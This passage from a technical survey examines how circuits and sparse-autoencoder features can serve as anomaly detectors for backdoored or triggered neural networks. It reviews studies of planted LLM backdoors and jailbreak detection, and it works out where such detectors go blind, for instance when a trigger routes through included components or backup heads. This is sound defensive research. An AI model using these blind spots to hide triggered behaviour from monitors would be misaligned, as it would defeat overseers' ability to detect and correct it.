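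Causal scrubbing can also detect some anomalies inside the circuit, because a hypothesis can specify what each component depends on. Suppose the hypothesis for the toy model is that *a* depends only on how visible an airplane's wings are. The experimenter can then replace *a* with its value from a trusted photograph whose wings are equally visible. If a trigger has raised *a* from 1 to 6, the replacement returns it to 1. The output drops from 15 to 5, so the divergence is 10 instead of 0. This test requires a more detailed hypothesis, which is harder to find and more likely to be wrong.

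### Evidence from backdoored and shifted inputs

No published study appears to have measured the AUROC of a backdoor detector based on the divergence between a circuit's output and the full model's output. The case for using this divergence to detect backdoors is inferred from related experiments.

The oldest of these is *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a defence that removes backdoors from image classifiers. The defender measures how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is on clean inputs, then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. In all three cases tested, the attack's success rate fell sharply once the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original network's. The remaining neurons work like a crude circuit. Since the smaller network no longer responds to the trigger, its output should differ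 from the full network's on triggered images and mostly agree on clean ones, as the divergence score requires. But *Fine-Pruning* did not measure the divergence on each image, only accuracy and attack success.

A more recent method replaces the circuit with a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect language model with a reference model fine-tuned to match its activations, and looks for groups of prompts on which the two still differ. In all eight backdoored models, the group with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal, compared with a threshold of 1.645, and always scored higher than similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor. This supports the idea that an imitation of normal processing stops matching the model when a backdoor is active. However, the test ranked groups of prompts,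 and a detector of single inputs cannot average over a group.

Whether a circuit would fail in the same way depends on how finely the designer divides the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal travels in a different subspace (set of directions in the activations) from the one the model normally uses to represent language. A circuit that included only the normal directions would omit this signal, so the divergence should be high. But if the circuit included whole attention heads and MLPs, the signal could pass through those components too, and the divergence could be low.

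Rai and colleagues found one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box, then tested each circuit on both tasks. They scored faithfulness so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with everything ablated. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. So a circuit's output can differ greatly from the full model's on a task other than the one the circuit was found for.

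Smaller changes had less consistent effects. Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people, in 136 pairs across three models. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. None of these variants is harmful, but the score would often rise on them because the circuit omits components that the model normally uses on other variants.

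Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the name circuit on sentences that repeat the correct name. One variant adds a remark, before John gives the drink, that Mary was happy. Another mentions Mary a third time. The table gives the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Gap |
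|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.365 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 0.604 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 1.947 |

The gap between the circuit and the full model grows as the prompts move further from the original, which is encouraging for using the gap as an anomaly score. The circuit does worse than the full model on the original prompts but better on the variants, so a detector that flagged only prompts where the circuit does worse would miss the variants. The table compares averages, so it doesn't show how much the scores of individual original and variant prompts overlap.

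Mean ablation causes part of the gap. Wang and colleagues had seen that, in the full model, the second "Mary" draws some of the attention that normally goes to the repeated "John". The circuit includes only the path from the repeated "John", so ablation blocks the path from the second "Mary". Blocking that path steers the circuit towards the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues think this gives a misleading account of how the model solves the task. It is less of a problem for a detector, because the second "Mary" did influence the full model along a path outside the circuit. But when they searched for new circuits on the two variants, they found all the same heads, with only some extra connections from the added words. The gap would probably be smaller for a circuit defined as a set of heads with all their connections intact.

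### Finding a separate circuit for each input

A designer can also find the components that mattered on each input and compare them with those that mattered on trusted inputs, instead of running one fixed circuit on every input. In the first toy model, *a*, *b* and *t* contribute 2, 3 and 0 to the output on the trusted input. They contribute 2, 3 and 10 when the trigger sets *t* to 1, and 12, 3 and 0 when it raises *a*. A contribution of 12 may be unusual enough to flag, so this method could catch the trigger that raises *a*, which the divergence score misses. But a detector that recorded only which components mattered would list *a* and *b* for both that trigger and the trusted input.

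The attribution features that Johnston and colleagues tested on quirky models are a simple version of this idea, with one estimated effect per component and no connections between components. A fuller version needs a good way to divide the network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues argue that anomaly detection depends mainly on progress in dividing networks well, and that it may not require a deep description of what each mechanism does.

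Comparing inputs separately can also reveal differences that a shared circuit hides. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, and most of its connections came from the circuits for the two separate tasks. If both mechanisms are normal, this is useful because one circuit can cover a varied trusted set. But if the trusted set contained many triggered inputs, the circuit could include the backdoor too.

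Rai and colleagues then grouped prompts by the connections that mattered on each one, without using task labels. On GPT-2 small, the method split a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. It also separated variants of a single task when neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For subtler differences, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. They did not test it on anomalies, and they left open how to assign a new prompt to a group. An offline detector might avoid that problem by grouping trusted and test inputs together and flagging any group with no trusted members.

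The best-tested detectors of this kind learn from labelled examples. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used one to find mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using a small number of active features. For each reasoning step, they traced the strongest influences back from the output to build a graph of features and tokens. They summarised each graph in statistics, such as how many features were active and how strongly they were connected. They trained a classifier on these statistics, using steps labelled correct or incorrect.

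The table gives the classifier's AUROC on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K (a set of maths word problems). The baselines include linear probes and measures of the model's confidence.

| Test data | Best baseline | Trained on the same data | Trained on one of the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

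The graphs contain information about errors that the baselines did not find. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied too early, and Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model solved the problem correctly. But even on arithmetic, the classifier wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps when set to catch 95% of the errors. Zhao and colleagues also think the method requires too much computation for routine use.

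The poor transfer between datasets is a bigger concern for anomaly detection, because the designer has no examples of the anomaly to train on. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) report more promising transfer for a detector of hallucinations (incorrect or unsupported statements). They train a neural network to classify graphs whose nodes are tokens and whose connections are the attention between tokens.

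A detector trained only on correct steps would also probably fail to find the errors in Zhao and colleagues' data. In their two-dimensional plot of the graph statistics, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. A classifier trained with labels can learn where that cluster is, but an outlier detector would treat most of the errors in this plot as normal. This may be because many errors come from the model's usual way of reasoning, in which case they are not mechanistic anomalies.

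## How an incomplete circuit causes false alarms and missed anomalies

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness as an average over many inputs, but a detector has to classify each input separately. A circuit that reproduces 99% of a model's behaviour on average can be slightly off on every input, or exact on 99 inputs in a hundred and completely wrong on the other. In the first case, a large divergence from the full model stands out. In the second, the detector can't easily distinguish the circuit's failures on normal inputs from anomalies.

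### Normal components that the search leaves out

Most searches rank components by their average effect over the trusted inputs, so rarely used components tend to rank low. Suppose one component changes the output by 0.05 on every trusted input, and another changes it by 2 but only on 1% of them. Their average effects are 0.05 and 0.02, so a search with a cutoff between those values leaves out the second component. The circuit's output is then off by 2 on any normal input that uses it.

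Rai and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Their prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what one box contained. A circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a designer had built the trusted set from questions about the first box, the detector would probably flag harmless questions about the eighth.

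They also varied how common a task was in the data used for the search. On GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on repeated sequences had negative faithfulness on the name task. A circuit found on data with 30% name prompts was 88% as faithful on names as one found on names alone, and at 40% the two were equally faithful. But the share changed in steps of 10 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a normal mechanism that appears in 1% or 0.1% of the trusted set.

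Even a change of wording can change the circuit a model uses. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The book on the table". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit covering the whole task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless ways.

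They tested whether sparse models, trained to have few nonzero parameters, avoid this problem. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore only mean that the same components do several unrelated jobs.

### How omitted components lower the AUROC

A simple model shows what these omissions cost. Suppose the divergence on normal inputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an anomaly adds 1 to the score without changing the spread. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then has mean 1 and standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

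AUROC = Φ(1/(σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

If each omitted component adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variances add, so four omitted components give σ = 1 and sixteen give σ = 2. The last column of the table uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs.

| Omitted components | σ | AUROC | Anomalies caught |
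|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 16 | 2 | 0.64 | 3% |

The anomaly is the same size in every row, and only the circuit's error on normal inputs changes. Even the best of these circuits misses most anomalies at this threshold.

Rarely used components don't produce a normal distribution, though, and the AUROC can understate the problem they cause. Suppose the circuit is exact on 98% of normal inputs and off by 1 on the other 2%, while every anomaly also scores 1. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch the anomalies also flags 2% of normal inputs. An operator who can accept only 1% false alarms will therefore catch no anomalies.

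### When a larger circuit hides the anomaly

Adding components to the circuit until the error is small solves the problem only as long as the added components don't carry the anomaly. For example, a model might add up four independent contributions, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, with standard deviations of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 on trusted inputs. A backdoor adds 1 to the output through *D*, the least important of the four.

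| Circuit | Normal variation explained | σ of the divergence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 75% | 2.29 | 0.62 |
| *A*, *B* | 94% | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| *A*, *B*, *C* | 99% | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Detection improves with each component until adding *D* makes the circuit the full model. The full model is perfectly faithful to itself, so every input scores 0 and the detector flags nothing. A designer without labelled anomalies can calculate the second column but not the last, and the full model has the best value in the second column. Always stopping one component early isn't safe either. If the backdoor used *B* instead, the circuit with *A* alone would still have an AUROC of 0.62, but every larger circuit in the table would have 0.5.

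Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has only 26 heads and omits nearly all the attention, but it keeps every MLP. If a trigger at the last token affected the answer only through MLPs, it would probably change the circuit's output almost as much as the full model's, so the divergence between the two would be low.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour with zero error, so a perfect score on trusted data doesn't show which components belong in the circuit. A designer could run several such circuits and use the highest divergence, which would catch an anomaly if any circuit omitted the anomaly's route. This would also raise more false alarms, because each circuit leaves out different normal components.

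### Completeness and backup heads

A circuit is complete if it contains all the components that the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues explain that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Their example is a model that contains two separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and gives the right answer if either of them works. *C*₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out *C*₂, which the model also uses.

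Their test removes the same set of components, *K*, from both the circuit *C* and the full model *M*, and compares what remains:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

where *F* is the average logit difference. If *K* is the whole of *C*₁, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through *C*₂. The score is therefore large and reveals the omission. A complete circuit should have a low score for every possible *K*.

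When a normal input makes *C*₁ fail and *C*₂ succeed, the full model gives the usual answer but the circuit, which lacks *C*₂, doesn't, so the detector can raise a false alarm. Redundancy also makes both halves hard to find. If an experimenter ablates one, the other takes over and the output stays the same, so a search that ablates one component at a time may miss both.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) traces incompleteness to these "OR gates", which standard searches often detect only partly. The paper breaks circuits into OR, AND and ADDER gates, and derives the minimum requirements for a circuit to be both faithful and complete.

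The name circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets to remove, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and every incompleteness score was small. They then built sets one component at a time, each time adding the component that most increased the score. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness also happens to be 87%, so it does well on the standard test, but it can fail badly once a few well-chosen components are removed.

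The average logit difference of the smaller circuit, which lacked the backup heads, was only 0.1 away from the full model's. Removing components at random quickly showed that this circuit was incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large scores for both circuits.

The eight backup heads, which take over when an experimenter removes the name movers, are the best example of what an ordinary test misses. Before the removal, four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors having backup components.

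Backup heads make it hard to choose the right circuit for a detector. Suppose a harmless but unusual wording disturbs the name movers and the backup heads supply "Mary" instead. A circuit without the backup heads will diverge from the full model and cause a false alarm. Including them prevents this. But if a trigger switches off the name movers and the backup heads supply the same correct answer, the larger circuit will reproduce this new mechanism and the detector will miss it. Ablating the rest of the model can also activate backup heads inside the circuit, which then reaches the answer by a route that the full model wasn't using.

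### How far the score depends on the method

The 87% for the name circuit is uncertain. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the specified tokens, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score. The score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean activations. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a substantially higher result than dividing the circuit's average by the full model's.

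A circuit that beats the full model is a problem for a detector, because the two outputs still differ. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore split faithfulness into two measures. One rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), penalises any departure from the full model in either direction:

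CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*,

where *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share *k* of the model's connections. The best possible value is 0. CMD is closer to what a detector needs, although it still summarises a whole task in one number and so doesn't show which inputs have large errors.

The table gives results for the name task on GPT-2 small. For each result, the researchers tested the circuit by inserting activations from prompts with a different answer.

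| How the circuit was found | CMD |
|---|---|
| Random ranking of connections | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, activations from other prompts | 0.38 |
| Attribution patching of connections, mean ablation | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching of connections, activations from other prompts | 0.03 |

The large improvement in the last row probably comes in part from using the same replacement to find and test the circuit. A designer who finds a circuit with one replacement and runs the detector with another could lose much of that improvement.

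Mueller and colleagues also used a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the connections directly. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81 at ranking true connections above false ones. Exact ablation of one connection at a time scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. They suggest that exact ablation may have done poorly because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection's effect separately.

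A different sample of inputs can also produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a component's importance varies from input to input even when researchers measure it exactly. Researchers average importance over a limited sample and then apply a cut-off, so small fluctuations change which connections are included in the circuit, though there may be a stable core. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

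*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. But filtering may be a poor choice for anomaly detection, because a component that matters on only a few normal inputs will look unstable, and removing it from the circuit causes the false alarms described above.

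### Poor scores on single inputs

Faithfulness varies even more between individual inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the scores for the middle half of the name sentences could span 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

Wu and colleagues think these extreme scores are largely harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become huge when the full model gives the two answers nearly equal logits. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, the faithfulness is 5,000%, but the two differences are only 0.49 apart. On another sentence, the full model might have a logit difference of 4 and the circuit 3. The faithfulness is then 75%, which looks much better, although the gap of 1 is about twice as large.

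In their experiments, the ratios were worst on prompts where the model's behaviour was weak, while the plain difference tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong. Their explanation is that when the behaviour gets stronger, most of the increase comes from the most important components, so the less important ones that the circuit leaves out make up a larger share of the total on weak prompts.

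This partly helps detection, because circuit–model divergence uses the difference between the outputs, not their ratio. But with a single threshold, most false alarms may occur on inputs that the model responds to strongly. A designer could test for this on held-out trusted data and set separate thresholds for weak and strong responses.

Adding components to a circuit doesn't steadily reduce its error on a single input either. On one of Wu and colleagues' prompts, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 connections was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away.

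### Active features and active mechanisms

Dividing the model more finely could help when normal and anomalous signals pass through the same head or MLP. Current methods mostly divide it by describing activations as combinations of features. Sharkey and colleagues point out that these methods identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active, where a mechanism is a computation that the network's parameters carry out.

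Suppose two image classifiers both have a feature for wings and a feature for checkerboards. Only one of them has a backdoor, in which the checkerboard feature increases the score for "airplane". When both classifiers receive a photo of an airplane with a checkerboard in the corner, the same two features are active in each. The classifiers differ in the parameters that connect the checkerboard feature to the "airplane" score.

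A detector that only lists active features would treat the two cases alike. It would flag this photograph even for the classifier without a backdoor if the trusted photographs contained no checkerboards. If some trusted photographs contained harmless checkerboards, it might miss a backdoor triggered only by a checkerboard and wings together, since both features would have appeared in the trusted photographs. To tell these cases apart, the detector has to measure how much each feature affected the answer and through which parameters.

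### Anomalies rarer than the circuit's errors

An average score is also uninformative about very rare behaviour. Suppose an anomaly occurs once in 100,000 inputs and changes the logit difference by 3.56, as much as the name task's whole effect. That anomaly would change the average by less than 0.00004. The average gap between the name circuit and the full model is 0.46, about 13,000 times larger, so improving the average score doesn't show whether the circuit covers the anomaly. Christiano's ε rule has the same problem, because an explanation that covers 87% of the trusted behaviour would qualify only with an ε of at least 0.13.

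A detector that checks each input separately can do better, but only if it very rarely flags normal inputs. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 1,000 normal inputs for every anomaly. Even if it catches every anomaly, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000. In the model with two normal distributions, this puts the threshold 4.26σ above the normal mean. An anomaly adds 1 to the score, so to catch half of the anomalies, the detector needs a σ of at most 0.23, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999. The circuit with σ = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.92, but it would catch only about 1% of anomalies at this false-alarm rate.

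The designer would also need to run the detector on about 300,000 held-out trusted inputs without a single alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. A second detector could recheck the flagged inputs. If both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, ten false alarms would remain for each real one. But two circuits found on the same trusted set would probably leave out many of the same rare components, so the detectors would make the same mistakes.

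### What a detector needs from a circuit

A circuit for anomaly detection therefore has to meet several requirements that a high average score doesn't guarantee:

- Its divergence from the full model must be small on nearly every held-out normal input. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.
- It must cover normal mechanisms that are rare in the trusted set. Finding separate circuits for groups of similar inputs, as Rai and colleagues do, may stop common mechanisms from crowding out rare ones.
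- It must stay close to the full model when an experimenter removes the same components from both, including sets chosen to make them differ.
- It must leave out anything that trusted inputs don't need. Wang and colleagues checked each head in their circuit by first removing some of the others. Restoring the head then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.
- It must separate normal and anomalous computations that share a component.

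The second and fourth requirements are hard to satisfy together because a component needed once in 10,000 normal inputs looks almost the same as one that is never needed. More trusted data can help distinguish them, if someone can verify that the data is clean.

The circuit can meet all of these requirements without anyone understanding it. Like Jenner's partial graph of the vault, it needs coverage but no labels. A computer can compare it with the full model on 300,000 inputs even if nobody can read it. This makes coverage a much more practical goal than full interpretability.

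But Kumar's objection to Christiano applies here too. A circuit can cover all the trusted data and still track something that accompanies a real diamond rather than the diamond itself. The divergence would then stay low even after a theft. Someone who understood the circuit might notice that no part of it represented the diamond. A designer who doesn't understand the circuit has to rely on trusted data varied enough to rule out such a circuit.

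## Sparse autoencoder features and reconstruction error as anomaly scores

Most of the circuits above consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, and a single head or MLP can handle several kinds of content. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, gives a finer division by approximating an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Ideally, each feature stands for one kind of content, such as wings or French text. A detector can then use which features are active, how strong they are, and how much of the activation their sum leaves out.

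### From an activation to features and back

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a list of feature strengths, *z*, and a decoder turns *z* into an approximation of the activation, *x̂*:

*z* = *g*(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Training determines the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is *b* plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The function *g* sets most of the strengths to zero. For example, some of the SAEs used in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* turn an activation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 strengths, of which about 100 are above zero on a typical input.

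Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *S*(*z*).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and *S* is a penalty for using many features. Common designs differ in how they keep *z* sparse:

- An L1 SAE sets negative strengths to zero and uses a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.
- A top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest strengths and needs no penalty.
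- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of features above it.

An SAE's design affects which scores are possible. A top-k SAE uses the same number of features for every activation, so that number can't rise on a strange input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) wanted to count active features, so they used only L1 SAEs in *At the Edge of Understanding*.

### Four scores from one encoding

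The designer encodes the trusted inputs and records how often each feature is active, along with the mean *μᵢ* and variance *vᵢ* of its strength. The designer can then score a new input in several ways.

- **Reconstruction error**, |*x* − *x̂*|². A high value means that the activation contains something the features don't cover.
- **Unseen features**, the number of features that are active on the new input but on no trusted input. Johnston and colleagues call this the L0 distance.
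- **Independent Mahalanobis distance**, √[Σ(*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² ÷ *vᵢ*], which ignores covariances between features. It can detect a familiar feature at an unusual strength, which the count of unseen features ignores.
- **Unusual combinations**, any measure of whether the active features normally occur together.

Suppose each activation of the airplane classifier is a vector of four numbers. Its SAE has features for wings, road and checkerboards along the first three axes, and no feature for the fourth. Half of the trusted photographs show airplanes, with a wing strength of 2 and no road, and the other half show trucks, with a road strength of 2 and no wings. None contains a checkerboard, but the SAE learned that feature from its own, more varied training data. The checkerboard feature has zero variance on the trusted photographs, so the designer adds 0.01 to every variance before dividing by it.

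| Photograph | Activation | Squared error | Unseen features | Independent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | (2, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Airplane with a checkerboard | (2, 0, 3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 30 |
| Airplane with a pattern the SAE lacks | (2, 0, 0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Airplane on a road | (2, 2, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.4 |

Reconstruction error and the unseen-feature count disagree on the two photographs with patterns. The SAE reconstructs the checkerboard well, so only the count detects it. The other pattern activates no feature and raises only the reconstruction error. Which score works depends on what the SAE learned, so a designer who doesn't know the trigger has a reason to use both.

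Neither score flags the airplane on a road, and neither does the independent distance, because the wings and road features are each at a normal strength. A Mahalanobis distance that includes covariances does flag it. Wings and roads never appeared together in the trusted photographs, so the airplane on a road gets a distance of 14, compared with 1 for the ordinary airplane.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes another test of combinations for image classifiers. The test compares an image's feature strengths with the average strengths for the predicted class, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in the same proportions. If the average airplane has strengths (2, 0, 0), the airplane on a road has a similarity of 0.71. A truck with a checkerboard has strengths (0, 2, 3), so its similarity would be 0 if the backdoor made the classifier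 answer "airplane".

The unseen-feature count also needs a large trusted set. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features that are each active on one normal input in 1,000, so a normal input activates ten of them on average. With 500 trusted inputs, each feature has a 61% chance of never activating on any of them, and a new normal input activates about six unseen features on average. With 5,000 trusted inputs, the average falls to 0.07.

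A graded score avoids the sharp line between seen and unseen. Suresh and colleagues combine one with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

*F*(*x*) = |*x* − *x̂*|² ÷ *s* + Σ *zᵢ* ln[(1 − *pᵢ*) ÷ *pᵢ*].

Here *s* is the median error on the SAE's training data and *pᵢ* is the share of training examples on which feature *i* is active. A feature that is active on half of those examples adds nothing to the score, while one that is active on 1% of them adds 4.6 for each unit of strength.

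### Results on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested two of these scores on their quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using top-k SAEs. The table gives average AUROCs separately for the arithmetic datasets and the rest.

| Detector | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.741 |
| Unseen SAE features | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.737 |
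| Independent distance on SAE features | 0.997 | 0.460 | 0.729 |

The SAE detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks as the detector that used plain activations. The AUROCs of the unseen-feature count and the activation detector had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers, and Johnston and colleagues conclude from this that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because when AUROCs cluster near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere, any two detectors that share this pattern will be highly correlated, even if they make different mistakes within a dataset.

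The SAE features did better than activations at single layers. On arithmetic, the unseen-feature count had an average AUROC of 0.989 per layer, compared with 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Combining layers removed most of this difference. Johnston and colleagues also had SAEs for fewer layers, so part of the single-layer difference may come from which layers they used.

The SAEs were trained on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning created a new direction for the faulty rule, these SAEs might have no feature for it, and the signal would end up in the reconstruction error, which neither of the tested scores uses. This can't fully explain the failures, because the raw activations contain whatever the SAE left out, and the detector based on them also did badly outside arithmetic. Both kinds of detector failed even on Sentiment, where Llama had learned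 the faulty rule. The unseen-feature count had an AUROC of 0.454 on that task.

### Whether features help at all

An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so it can make existing information easier to use but can't add any. Jenner and colleagues suggested testing whether SAEs help in this way by checking whether simple anomaly detectors work better on features than on activations. On the quirky models, the detectors did not work better on features.

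In a larger comparison of classifiers trained with labels, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five kinds of probe on raw activations and then from the same five plus SAE probes. An SAE probe did best on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few or one answer was rare. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example because they were in another language.

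A probe learns from labels which direction in the activations matters. An anomaly detector has no such labels, so it depends more on how the activation is divided into features. It could therefore still benefit from an SAE even though these probes didn't, but the result weakens the general case for expecting an improvement.

### High error on ordinary text

Reconstruction error can be high on an input that isn't anomalous. Engels and colleagues measured the error on ordinary text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation typically explained 70% to 95% of the token-to-token variation in the error's size, and another linear function predicted about half of the error vector itself. Larger SAEs had lower errors overall, but their errors were mostly highest on the same tokens as those of smaller SAEs.

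Some of the reconstruction error may remain however large the SAE is. In the middle layers, the part that a linear function couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part differs fundamentally from the rest of the error and contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn.

A single threshold on reconstruction error is a poor choice because normal error varies between tokens. Suppose common words have an error of about 1 and chemical names an error of about 9. An anomaly that raises the error on a common word from 1 to 5 would still score lower than a normal chemical name. The designer could instead predict the error from the activation, using a function fitted to trusted data, and score only the excess over that prediction. The common word would then score about 4 and normal tokens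 about 0. This method would fail if the anomaly also changed the activation in a way that raised the predicted error. SAEs also reconstruct activations more easily near the start of a text, so the designer should compare tokens at similar positions.

### Typos, jailbreaks and unsafe responses

Suresh and colleagues tested the energy score on a small GPT-2 model they had trained only on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They then added typos to some words. The table gives the AUROC for separating misspelled stories from clean ones.

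| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

This is better evidence for SAEs than the quirky models provide, especially for the smaller change. With typos in 20% of words, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated across individual texts (−0.07), so they probably measure different properties. But the energy score measures unfamiliarity rather than harm. It averaged 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for passages from Shakespeare.

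The results on jailbreaks were much weaker. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded. Of the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed prompts activated 5.3. A one-class classifier that used only the number of extra active features classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing that the jailbreak failed. The test contained no ordinary requests, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate in normal use.

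*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* compares SAE scores with stronger baselines for detecting unsafe responses, including toxic language and replies to jailbreaks. Its detectors were trained only on safe examples, about 206,000 for each model. They grouped these examples into clusters with similar features and compared each new response with the nearest cluster. One detector measured the distance to the cluster's centre, using only the features most often active on safe data. The other used the reconstruction error of an SAE adjusted to fit that cluster. The table averages the results for five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

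| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of several normal distributions, on activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Distance from the nearest cluster, on SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
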